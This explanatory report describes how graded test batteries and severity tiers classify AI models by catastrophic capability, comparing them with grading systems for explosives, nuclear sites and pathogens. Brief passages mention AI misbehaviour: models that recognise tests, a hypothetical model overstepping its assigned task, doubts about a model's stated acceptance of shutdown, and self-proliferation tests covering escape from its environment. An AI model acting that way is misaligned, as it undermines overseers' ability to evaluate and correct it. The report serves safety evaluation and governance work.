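# Graded test batteries for classifying AI systems by catastrophic capability before release

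## What a graded test battery is and what it decides

A graded test battery is a fixed set of tests, ordered by difficulty or severity, used to decide which safeguards a newly trained AI model needs before outsiders can use it. The combined results place the model on a scale of how much catastrophic harm it could do or help someone do, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Each step on the scale has its own safeguards, which range from ordinary filters, through close monitoring and access for vetted customers only, to no release at all.

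OpenAI faced this decision in the summer of 2026 with its model Astra. Internal tests showed large advances in hacking skill, and in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (the document that sets out how OpenAI grades its models). OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. It then ran further tests and placed the model at Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. With suitable tools and access, Astra could break into many kinds of well-defended system through previously unknown flaws, without a human directing every stage. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which required stronger safeguards.

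In August, doubt alone changed how OpenAI handled the model, which is fairly typical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. A developer who wants to release a model with light safeguards needs evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which is harder to get than evidence that it has one.

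### The terms, in one example

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its finished model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer begins with a threat model, which describes who would cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. In this example, a small gang with ordinary computer skills has to get into the hospital's network, spread from machine to machine, and lock the staff out of patient records. The gang can choose a target and demand a ransom on its own, but it would need the model's help with the technical steps in between.

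How much a dangerous capability would matter depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the tools they already have. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the direct way to measure uplift. Testers ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and compare the success rates. If 2 of 40 volunteers take over a practice network with the usual tools, and 14 of 40 do so when they also have the model, the success rate rises from 5% to 35%, an uplift of 30 percentage points.

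That figure depends heavily on what counts as a usual tool. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. If last year's model counted as a usual tool, every new model could show a small uplift while the total uplift kept growing.

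Trials with volunteers are slow, so the developer also builds a battery of four tests that the model takes alone:

- find a planted flaw in a short program;
- find a flaw in a full-size program and prove that it is usable;
- take over a simulated office network that nobody is defending;
- take over a network with up-to-date software and defenders on watch.

The developer can now define severity levels, which rank how much catastrophic harm a system could cause or enable (companies also call them "tiers" or "safety levels"). The simplest rule would put a model at level 1 if it passes no test harder than the short program, and at level 4 if it succeeds against the defended network. A usable rule also has to cover results that don't follow the order of difficulty, such as a model that fails on the full-size program but takes over the undefended network.

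A capability threshold is the stated ability at which a system moves to a higher severity level. The threshold for level 3 might read: "the model can take a gang with ordinary skills through a complete attack on a poorly defended hospital." The test, however, takes place in a simulated office. OpenAI's framework distinguishes the capability threshold from the relevant test scores, which it calls "indicative thresholds". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its definition of these as performance levels, fixed in advance, which indicate that a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from not knowing whether a model with such a score has actually reached the threshold.

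### Capability, propensity and risk

The hospital battery measures capability, which is what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it done. Propensity is what the system tends to do. A test of propensity would give the model a routine maintenance job on the hospital's network and check whether it broke into machines it hadn't been told to touch. Risk is the probability and size of harm, which depends on how many gangs would try and how good the hospital's backups are, among other things. Updating the hospital's software would lower the risk without changing the model's capability.

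In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues separated tests of dangerous capability from tests of propensity, which they called alignment evaluations. They expected alignment to be harder to test, because good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about other settings. For example, a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Developers still separate the two kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing that accompanied the model's release, has one chapter on alignment, including whether Astra obeys restrictions, and another on capabilities under the Preparedness Framework.

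Capability alone usually sets the level, even though a well-behaved model is safer than a badly behaved one. Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment (a model that applies its abilities harmfully without anyone asking it to). This assumption is hard to fault for misuse, since someone with bad intentions will eventually use a widely available model, but it is deliberately pessimistic for misalignment. Developers consider propensity at the next stage, when they have to show that their safeguards are good enough for a model at that level. Practice varies somewhat, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, tells its signatories to define tiers by capability but lets them add propensities and estimates of risk.

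The distance from capability to risk is larger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, reads the AI company Anthropic's first scale as an attempt to measure catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly, through observable things such as test results. On that reading, the scale has serious gaps. Anthropic's policy judged models one at a time, although several models that each fall below a threshold might exceed it together. It also counted only devastation that a model "directly caused", which excludes, for example, an arms race between states set off by advanced AI. Shevlane and colleagues similarly concede that a model may later gain abilities by using other models as tools, or that society may turn out less resilient than people expected.

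These objections are strong if a severity level is read as a probability of disaster. They are weaker if level 3 means only that the model can do the things listed under level 3. Kasirzadeh also points out that such a scale is ordinal, so it ranks models without measuring how far apart they are. Other things equal, a model at level 4 is more dangerous than one at level 2, but not necessarily twice as dangerous.

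### Why grade at all

A developer could use a single threshold instead of levels. Amazon's policy does roughly this, with the development team applying safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a "Critical Capability Threshold". A single threshold is easy to state and takes less work, because every additional level needs its own definition, tests and safeguards, but it is hard to place. If the hospital developer sets it low, a model that finds flaws in short programs gets the same restrictions as one that defeats a defended network. If it is set high, the developer does nothing until a dangerous model already exists.

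Having several levels allows safeguards to increase with the danger. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model was rated Critical, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older model to all customers of Daybreak Red, its access programme for authorised security work, and the newer one to a select group of them, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. For access, the difference between the two levels was a delay of a few weeks for some customers, which seems modest, though other safeguards may have differed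 more.

Grading also gives developers early warning. Shevlane and colleagues asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could follow a capability as it approached a danger threshold. If last year's model could handle only the full-size program, and this year's takes over the undefended network in half of its attempts, the developer knows to start on the level 4 safeguards now. The EU Code of Practice requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Without such a tier, the tests can't give warning of further progress. Even with one, the warning isn't certain, because some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, as Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge, and a model could skip a tier.

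A graded battery also saves effort. The Frontier Model Forum notes that for models behind the frontier, it is usually enough to compare them on standard benchmarks with an older model that developers already judged safe. Developers can keep the slow and costly trials with human participants for models that might be near a threshold.

Grading could in principle allow comparison between developers, but so far it mostly does not, because they lack a common scale. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, a model that substantially helped a person with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon would reach High at OpenAI and "CBRN-3" at Anthropic, while Microsoft might have called it High or Critical depending on how skilled the person was. So a reader who sees "High" in two companies' reports cannot conclude that the two models are equally dangerous. *A Safety and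 Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says there is "no common measuring stick" and calls for the government to supply one.

### From 2023 to late 2026

Before 2023, tests of AI models mostly looked for problems like bias, toxicity and false statements. In an early exception, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for "self-proliferation" before their wider release. Self-proliferation includes breaking out of the model's environment, earning money and running more copies of AI systems.

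Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes made the general case for such tests in May 2023. They wanted tests aimed at harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and listed nine dangerous capabilities, from hacking and weapons acquisition to persuasion. They proposed that developers use the results to make decisions about training, release and security, and delay or pause a training run if a result was worrying enough. The paper described good tests but did not define severity levels.

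Anthropic published the first company policy in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. It permits several tiers but leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026. Government testing under a US executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

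In late 2026 each developer therefore still uses its own scale, and can change it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. Revising a scale in light of new evidence is sensible, but when the company that writes the scale also has a model close to the top of it, an outsider will have trouble telling whether a new definition is an improvement or just suits the company.

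On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they had better ways to monitor their models, as Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better prediction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of this score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 in OpenAI's later models, while skill at mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. It also reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity "alongside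 other evaluations", in the words of Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Perplexity tracks general ability and does not measure hacking and biology separately, so developers could not use even a comparable score to assign a model a severity level in either area. They could use it to decide when to run the battery. The Frontier Model Forum already describes a similar use, in which developers measure perplexity on scientific text during training, before ordinary benchmarks are informative.

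### The order of work

Building a battery takes longer than the hospital example suggests. The builder has to define the levels first, because tests written before the levels tend to measure whatever is easy to test. The builder then needs tests whose difficulty distinguishes neighbouring levels. Some of the content is itself dangerous. A realistic exam in weapon-making would teach part of the subject, so the builder needs harmless substitutes or tight control over who sees the questions.

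Then someone has to run the tests, with the tools, time and computing power that a serious attacker would have, and convert the scores into one level. That level needs checking before anyone relies on it, partly because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, as Bengio and colleagues report. The last step is to decide who sets the thresholds, who runs the tests and who sees the results. This decision affects every earlier step, because a company that writes its own scale also chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing.

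## How explosives, nuclear sites and pathogens are graded

Regulators were grading dangerous materials and sites long before large AI models existed. The system for explosives is the closest to a graded test battery, because laboratories heat, strike and burn samples under fixed rules, and the results determine how a product may be transported. The US Department of Energy grades its nuclear sites by calculation, and biologists grade pathogens largely by judgement.

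### Explosives

The rules are in the United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019). A UN committee adopted the first version in 1984, and the latest is UNECE's *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2025), an amendment to the eighth edition from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. The tests come in numbered series, and their results answer the questions in a flow chart:

- Series 1: does the substance have explosive properties at all?
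- Series 2: is it too insensitive to count as an explosive?
- Series 3 and 4: is it too unstable to transport, either loose or in its packaging?
- Series 5, 6 and 7: to which of six divisions does it belong?

An eighth series deals with one family of blasting materials.

One of the manual's worked examples is musk xylene, a synthetic perfume ingredient from a chemical family that includes explosives.

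In Series 1, testers try three ways of setting the substance off. First, they fill a 40-centimetre steel tube with it, fire a charge against one end, and record a "+" if the whole tube breaks up or the blast punches a hole in a steel plate at the far end. Musk xylene broke up the whole tube. Second, they heat a sample in a small steel tube with a hole in its lid. They start with a 20-millimetre hole and move to smaller ones, which let more pressure build up, until the tube bursts into three or more pieces. They then work back up until three trials at the same size produce no explosion. The result is the largest hole at which the sample exploded, and 1 millimetre or more counts as "+". For musk xylene it was 5 millimetres. Third, they apply a flame to a sample inside a closed vessel. Musk xylene didn't ignite. A "+" in any one test means the substance has explosive properties, so musk xylene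 has them.

Series 2 repeats these tests but makes a "+" harder to get. A plastic spacer 5 centimetres thick weakens the shock, and the hole in the heating test must be at least 2 millimetres across. Musk xylene withstood the weaker shock and again didn't ignite, but its 5-millimetre result in the heating test was still enough for a "+". One "+" is again sufficient, so musk xylene was not too insensitive to count.

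In Series 3, the testers then check whether the substance is stable enough to transport. They keep it at 75 °C for 48 hours, rub it, burn a small amount and drop weights on it. It fails the drop test if at least one of six samples explodes at 2 joules or less, which is about the energy of a 1-kilogram weight falling 20 centimetres. Musk xylene needed 25 joules, or 5 kilograms falling half a metre, and it also passed the other three tests. A substance that fails the drop test can still go on to Series 4, where its maker can package it to make it less sensitive and the testers drop the package from 12 metres.

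Musk xylene was now provisionally classed as an explosive, and the testers used Series 6 to find out how a shipment of it would behave. They fired a detonator inside a full 50-kilogram drum, and then tried an igniter. Both caused only local decomposition, so the testers could skip the next test, on a stack of drums. Finally, they put three drums over a wood fire. The main criteria for that test are as follows.

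| Division | What happens in the fire |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | A substantial part of the load explodes at once |
| 1.2 | No mass explosion, but something pierces an aluminium screen 4 metres away, or a metal fragment flies off with more than 20 joules |
| 1.3 | None of the above, but a fireball reaches past the screens, burning material flies more than 15 metres, or 100 kilograms burn in under 35 seconds |
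| 1.4 | None of the above, but flames reach more than 1 metre beyond the fire, burning material flies more than 5 metres, a screen has a dent deeper than 4 millimetres, a metal fragment carries more than 8 joules, or 100 kilograms burn in under 330 seconds |

The musk xylene burned slowly, with black smoke, and met none of these criteria. Because nobody makes it for its explosive effect either, the worked example excludes it from the class as "not an explosive".

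That result is consistent with the first test, in which the substance broke up a steel tube, because Series 1 measures what a substance can do when it is confined and hit hard, while Series 6 measures what a shipment does in a fire or after an accident inside one package. The manual's other worked example is a substance made to explode. It skipped Series 1 and 2, and in Series 6 a single drum left a crater, which put it in Division 1.1.

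The United Nations states that the numerical order of the six divisions does not reflect the degree of hazard. For example, REACH Online's *Classification criteria*, a copy of EU chemicals law, says Division 1.5 is for substances that could explode all at once but are so insensitive that they are very unlikely to do so. A bad accident with such a substance would be worse than anything in Division 1.4. The numbers mix how bad an explosion would be with how easily it would begin, and a single ranking can't show both.

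The results also depend on the equipment. The manual describes seven drop tests and recommends one, but laboratories may still use the others. Two common military explosives fail on an American machine but pass on the recommended German one. Physical form matters too. In the Series 2 shock test, the same explosive gives a "+" as loose flakes and a "−" as a cast block. The UN admits that its procedures will not "unerringly lead to a proper classification", and it lets national authorities drop, change or add tests where they can justify it.

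### Nuclear sites

Grades for US government nuclear sites are calculated, because a real test would mean letting a site's contents escape. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) describes the method and the scale, which runs from Category 1, the most dangerous, down to "below Category 3".

The Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories are based on how far the consequences of an accident would reach. An accident at a Category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site boundary, and one at a Category 2 facility could cause significant harm elsewhere on the site. *Table 3.1 Nuclear Hazard Categories Summary*, in the 1992 version of the department's standard, defines Category 3 as "only significant localized consequences".

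To find the category, an operator does not have to model an accident. It lists the radioactive materials in the building and compares the amounts with a table of threshold quantities. The department worked out the thresholds beforehand, from assumptions about how much of each material would escape, how the weather would spread it and what dose people would receive. Where a building holds several materials, the operator divides each amount by its threshold and adds up the results:

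q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + q₃/T₃ + …

Here q is the amount of a material in the building and T is the threshold for that material. If the sum of q/T across materials reaches 1, the building belongs in the category. A building with 60% of the threshold amount of one material and 50% of another scores 1.1, so it qualifies even though neither material would be enough alone. Anthropic's first scale for AI models had no such rule.

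The top category works differently and relies partly on judgement. *Hazard Category 1*, a section of the Department of Energy's 1992 standard, puts one class of large reactor there by default and lets a senior official add other facilities.

Calculating a grade costs little and endangers nobody, but two people with the same inventory will get the same answer only if they use the same assumptions. For a time, the Department of Energy did not require its contractors to do so. In 2021 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, objected that the department allowed three different methods at once. According to the department's account of the review, the board wanted it to stop using one of them, a separate version for nuclear weapons sites, as "not technically justified". The board's staff thought this version made optimistic assumptions about how the lungs absorb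 radioactive material and could place a facility in too low a category. That facility would then get a less thorough safety analysis, so the error could go unnoticed until an accident.

Operators also have some room in deciding what to count. In 2007 guidance, the Department of Energy clarified when an operator may leave out sealed sources, adjust a threshold, or divide a facility into segments and grade each one separately. Dividing a building makes sense if a fire in one part can't reach the other, but it can also give the operator a lower category without removing any material.

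### Pathogens

Biologists grade pathogens by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. Experts place each microbe in one of four risk groups according to how seriously it harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. A biosafety level covers a laboratory's building, equipment and working practices. Level 1 is a basic teaching laboratory, and at level 4 staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. People often confuse the two scales because both run from 1 to 4, but a group 3 microbe does not always belong in a level 3 laboratory.

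The danger also depends on what people do with the microbe and how well they do it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization advised laboratories to run genetic tests on patient samples at the equivalent of level 2, but to grow the virus only at level 3. Growing the virus greatly increases the amount present in the laboratory.

Neither scale is based on a physical test like the steel tube or the wood fire. Experts cannot release a virus in a city to see how far it spreads, so they infer its danger from past outbreaks, animal studies and laboratory accidents. Their assessment can also vary by country, since a disease is a smaller threat where most people are vaccinated against it.

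In the 4th edition of its *Laboratory biosafety manual*, WHO moved away from matching a pathogen's risk group to the biosafety level of the same number, and asked laboratories to balance their safety measures against the actual risk of the work. The manual's five steps are to gather information, evaluate the risks, develop a strategy for controlling them, put the measures in place, and review the result. Every laboratory meets a set of core requirements. The manual also has sections on "heightened control measures" and "maximum containment measures", according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022).

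This fits the safeguards to the work better than matching numbers did, but it is harder for outsiders to check. An inspector can easily see whether a group 3 microbe is in a level 3 laboratory, but checking whether a laboratory evaluated its own risks well takes another expert, who may disagree. According to ABSA International, WHO provides blank forms and four completed examples. These should make assessments more alike, though two careful laboratories could still reach different conclusions about the same experiment.

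### Why the explosives tests work

Explosives suit a test battery partly because the product being tested stays the same. Drums on a truck should behave like the drums in the test fire if they have the same contents and packaging. The manual has testers record the main ingredients to within 2% and note the sample's density. A minor change to a box can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion, so in Britain the Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *UN test results*, includes new packaging among the reasons to test a product, even if the explosive inside is an old one.

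People also know how explosives cause harm. A package in transit may get hot, fall, rub against something or catch fire, and each of these has its own test. The harm is easy to see, as a crater or a hole in a metal plate. If an authority suspects some other danger in transit, it can ask for another test.

Trials can be repeated, but the manual requires few of them. Six drops will usually catch a frequent reaction but often miss a rare one. If a substance explodes in half of all drops at a given energy, the chance of six drops without an explosion is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If it explodes in one drop out of ten, the chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Testers partly make up for this by using the worst result instead of the average. For example, they run the shock test twice unless the first sample detonates, and classify the substance by the more severe outcome.

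Small-scale tests come before large-scale ones. The series numbers give the order in which people assess the results, which need not be the order of testing. For a new substance not designed as an explosive, the UN advises laboratories to start with Series 3, because its small samples make an unexpected reaction less likely to hurt anyone. The drop test takes 40 cubic millimetres of material, less than a peppercorn, while the fire test on musk xylene took 150 kilograms. If the substance passes Series 3, the laboratory can skip Series 1 and go straight to Series 2. A decisive result also ends the testing early. For example, when a whole stack of packages explodes almost at once, the product goes into Division 1.1 and no fire test is needed.

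Finally, everyone knows the pass marks before the test begins. HSE tells laboratories to get its agreement to any deviation before they start, and the UN asks classifiers not to vary Series 5 to 7 unless they are ready to justify it internationally. Agreeing on the marks took work, and an older report from a United Nations expert committee records a suggestion that members watch film of packages breaking open to help them decide what should count as a criterion. Fixed criteria also need protection from quiet changes later. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that when the US Department of Energy updated its nuclear safety rule, it dropped the option of replacing its grading standard with a "successor document". The safety board had complained that such a document might not go through the federal rulemaking process.

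Some people have proposed copying these systems for AI, and some of their advantages carry over. Testers can repeat most automated trials on a model far more often than they can burn drums, and they can also use cheap screening and set criteria in advance. But an AI system is not a stable object, and its mechanism of harm is not well understood. The same model can do more next month if someone gives it better tools or instructions. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a thousand repeats could all be wrong in the same way. The harm also usually depends on what people do with the model's help, and nobody yet knows how to set a pass mark for that as clear as the 20-joule threshold for fragments.

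## Defining the severity levels

A severity level for AI has to describe what people could do with a model's help, in words that two testers would read the same way. Many current descriptions are too loose for that. According to METR's comparison of company policies, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, says it will monitor any capabilities that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", a phrase that would also cover a search engine. G42 offers it only as a starting point and is more specific about biology, but a tester who had only this wording wouldn't know what to test or when to stop.

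### From a vague level to a testable one

Suppose the developer in the hospital example has written "Level 3: the model could facilitate serious cyberattacks." The developer first needs to specify the attacker, because a model that is no use to a professional hacker may greatly help a beginner. The description must be specific enough for the testers to know whom to recruit, so "a gang" is too vague. The developer chooses three people who have worked in IT support but never in security, and gives them four weeks.

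The developer next specifies the harm, because "serious" could mean an afternoon's disruption or many deaths. In the developer's description, the gang locks staff out of patient records for three days at a 400-bed hospital whose software is a year out of date.

The developer also needs to set a limit on the help, since "facilitate" covers everything from explaining a term to running the whole attack. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) provides a scale of autonomy that the developer could borrow. At 0, a system only responds to prompts. At 2, it carries out multi-step plans while people check on it along the way, and at 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment. The developer chooses 2, so the model does the technical work while the gang picks the target and approves each stage.

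Finally, the developer needs a baseline, and decides on whatever software and reference material anyone could get for free on 1 January 2026, excluding AI systems. The new level might read:

> *Level 3: Three-person teams with experience in IT support but none in security have four weeks to lock staff out of patient records for three days, at a 400-bed hospital with year-old software. The model does the technical work and the team approves each stage. At least 25% of teams succeed, and the success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher than for teams using only free, non-AI tools from 1 January 2026.*

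The figures are invented, but they show how the level would work. At the success rates in the earlier trial, 35% with the model and 5% without it, the model reaches level 3. People who disagree about the level can now argue about something specific, such as whether 25% is too high.

Level 4 should differ from level 3 in as few respects as possible. If level 4 describes the same gang attacking up-to-date software with defenders on watch, almost any model that reaches level 4 will also reach level 3. If it describes a team of experts attacking a power grid, a model could reach level 4 but not level 3, because it could help the experts without being much use to the gang.

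### The wording of current scales

Company levels cover the same four elements unevenly. The table below breaks down the biological and chemical weapons levels that METR collected in December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The last row shows what developers agree to when they sign the EU's Code of Practice.

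| Level | Actor | Help or ability | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "known biological or chemical threats" | "tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or nobody | enables the expert to develop the threat, or does all the laboratory work "without human intervention" | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or "a regulated or novel biological threat" if the model works alone | none stated |
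| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | none stated |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | "moderately resourced state programs" | "substantially uplift" | weapons development, for example through "novel weapons design" | none stated |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | additional "expected harm at severe scale" | no generative AI |
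| EU Code of Practice, any tier | left to the developer | "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable" | left to the developer | left to the developer |

The wording comes from documents that the companies issued between April and September 2025, according to a list of versions from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Companies change this wording often. Anthropic now calls its chemical and biological levels CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026.

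The levels in the table are defined with words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially", and none gives a success rate. Two careful testers could disagree about whether an uplift of 10 percentage points fits any of these words. Under the EU Code, developers should be able to measure the tiers, but they choose the measure themselves. A sample framework that METR wrote for developers describes the top tier as risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. This definition is nearly circular, and a company would have to add its own threat models and test results before anyone could apply it.

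The order of the levels is less clear than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. The levels therefore differ mainly in novelty. A model that helped thousands of novices make a known weapon could cause more deaths than one that helped a few experts design a new one. A specialised design tool might also help those experts but be useless for teaching novices, in which case it would meet the definition of Critical but not of High. Anthropic's two levels have the same problem, because the actor changes from a person with a science degree at the lower level to a state weapons programme at the higher one.

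Microsoft deals with this by allowing more than one way to reach a level. A model is Medium if it gives an expert some help making a known weapon. It is High if it gives meaningful help to an expert making a new weapon, or to someone with a general science education making a known one. It is Critical if the new weapon is highly dangerous, or if the person making the known one has little skill. These definitions show how Microsoft weighs skill against novelty, but they do not quantify "meaningful".

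### How precise the thresholds are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the highest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition to define them. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes risk tolerance. Copying competitors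 would therefore give a company little help in setting a precise threshold.

These scores don't directly measure how precise capability thresholds are. A company can say exactly what a model must do to reach a level without saying how many deaths it would tolerate, and OpenAI's 2021 baseline is precise in this way. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they recorded whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that young industries naturally score poorly against standards from older ones.

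Instead, they want two numbers for each level, one for the risk and one for the safeguards. For the hospital developer, the rule might be that if 25% of teams succeed with the model, its filters must block 99% of requests for help with such attacks. An outsider could check both figures, and would notice if the company later changed 25% to 40%.

Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds instead of numbers because it wants flexibility while understanding of these risks is still changing. This is reasonable, since a precise number can measure the wrong thing. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Anyone can check whether a model scored above 70% on a quiz, but the score doesn't show whether the model would help a real attacker. The law may also encourage vagueness, because a vague promise is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues report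 that under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

### Harm, scenarios or capabilities

Most developers define their levels by what a model can do. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues for basing tiers on expected harm where it can be estimated, on scenarios where it can't, and on capabilities only where scenarios fail too. The paper followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

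For attacks on hospitals, a simple estimate of expected harm is:

expected damage per year = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 gangs each attempt one attack a year, a successful attack causes 20 million dollars in damage, and the model raises the chance of success from 5% to 35%. Expected annual damage rises by 1.2 billion dollars, from 200 million to 1.4 billion. If the top tier starts at 1 billion dollars of extra damage a year, the model belongs in it. With 100 gangs, the increase is 600 million dollars and the model falls into a lower tier, even though its test results are the same.

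Caputo and colleagues see several advantages in such a calculation. The public learns how much risk it is accepting, not merely that a model has an alarming skill. A developer can see whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe, and regulators can add up the risk from several companies. Eventually, people could compare a model's risks with its benefits, although Caputo and colleagues think benefits are still too hard to measure.

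Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the best place to start, because companies already report attacks and because AI will probably cause small harms to easy targets before it causes large harms to hard ones. Estimates for other dangers would be much weaker. Few groups have attempted a biological attack, so nobody has a good figure for the number of attempts. They also accept that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate at all. Developers also know little about how many criminals there are or what they want. The memo suggests government AI safety institutes could supply some of this information.

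Legislators have started to set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the thresholds for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with the same figures. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft borrows language from California's AI laws and would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of harm on that scale. These thresholds are far below the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind in 2023.

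Fixed figures like these define what counts as a catastrophe, but not how probable one must be to count as foreseeable. Two experts could agree that an attack on a power grid would cost more than 1 billion dollars and still disagree about whether a chance of 1 in 1,000 makes it foreseeable. Past events can't resolve this disagreement either, since Baker Botts found no damage over 1 billion dollars and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed.

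Using scenarios avoids some of these estimates. Caputo and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of harmful events, then assigning the top tier when a scenario could happen in full and lower tiers when only parts of it could. Meta has used a version of this approach. The Meta framework that METR included in its comparison began with outcomes such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, then described what would have to happen first, including small groups being able to reliably carry out complex laboratory work. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still starts from specific catastrophic outcomes. Scenarios give testers something specific to simulate, but any list of them will be incomplete, so a model that can't complete any listed scenario may still be dangerous in some other way.

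Capability levels are the easiest to apply, because testers can observe a capability directly instead of guessing how many gangs exist. Two laboratories that run the same test should also get similar answers. Caputo and colleagues accept that this approach is simpler but list three weaknesses. Models have "jagged" abilities, so a model may fail an easy test and pass a hard one. The result doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. And a test gives only a lower bound on capability, because someone else may get the same model to do more.

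Better safeguards, such as improved filters, can also move a system into a lower tier of expected harm without changing its capability level. A builder who uses expected harm therefore needs two grades, one before safeguards to decide which are necessary and one afterwards to check whether they were enough. Expected harm also depends on who has access to the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, for use by employees and for release to outsiders, and the same model would have a different expected harm at each stage.

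In practice the approaches overlap. Google DeepMind says it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines its Critical Capability Levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI also derives its thresholds from threat models. This is probably the best arrangement for a test battery, because the builder can use expected harm, however rough, to decide where a threshold belongs, and then express the threshold as a capability that testers can check. But companies rarely publish the estimate of harm that justified a threshold, so outsiders see only the capability.

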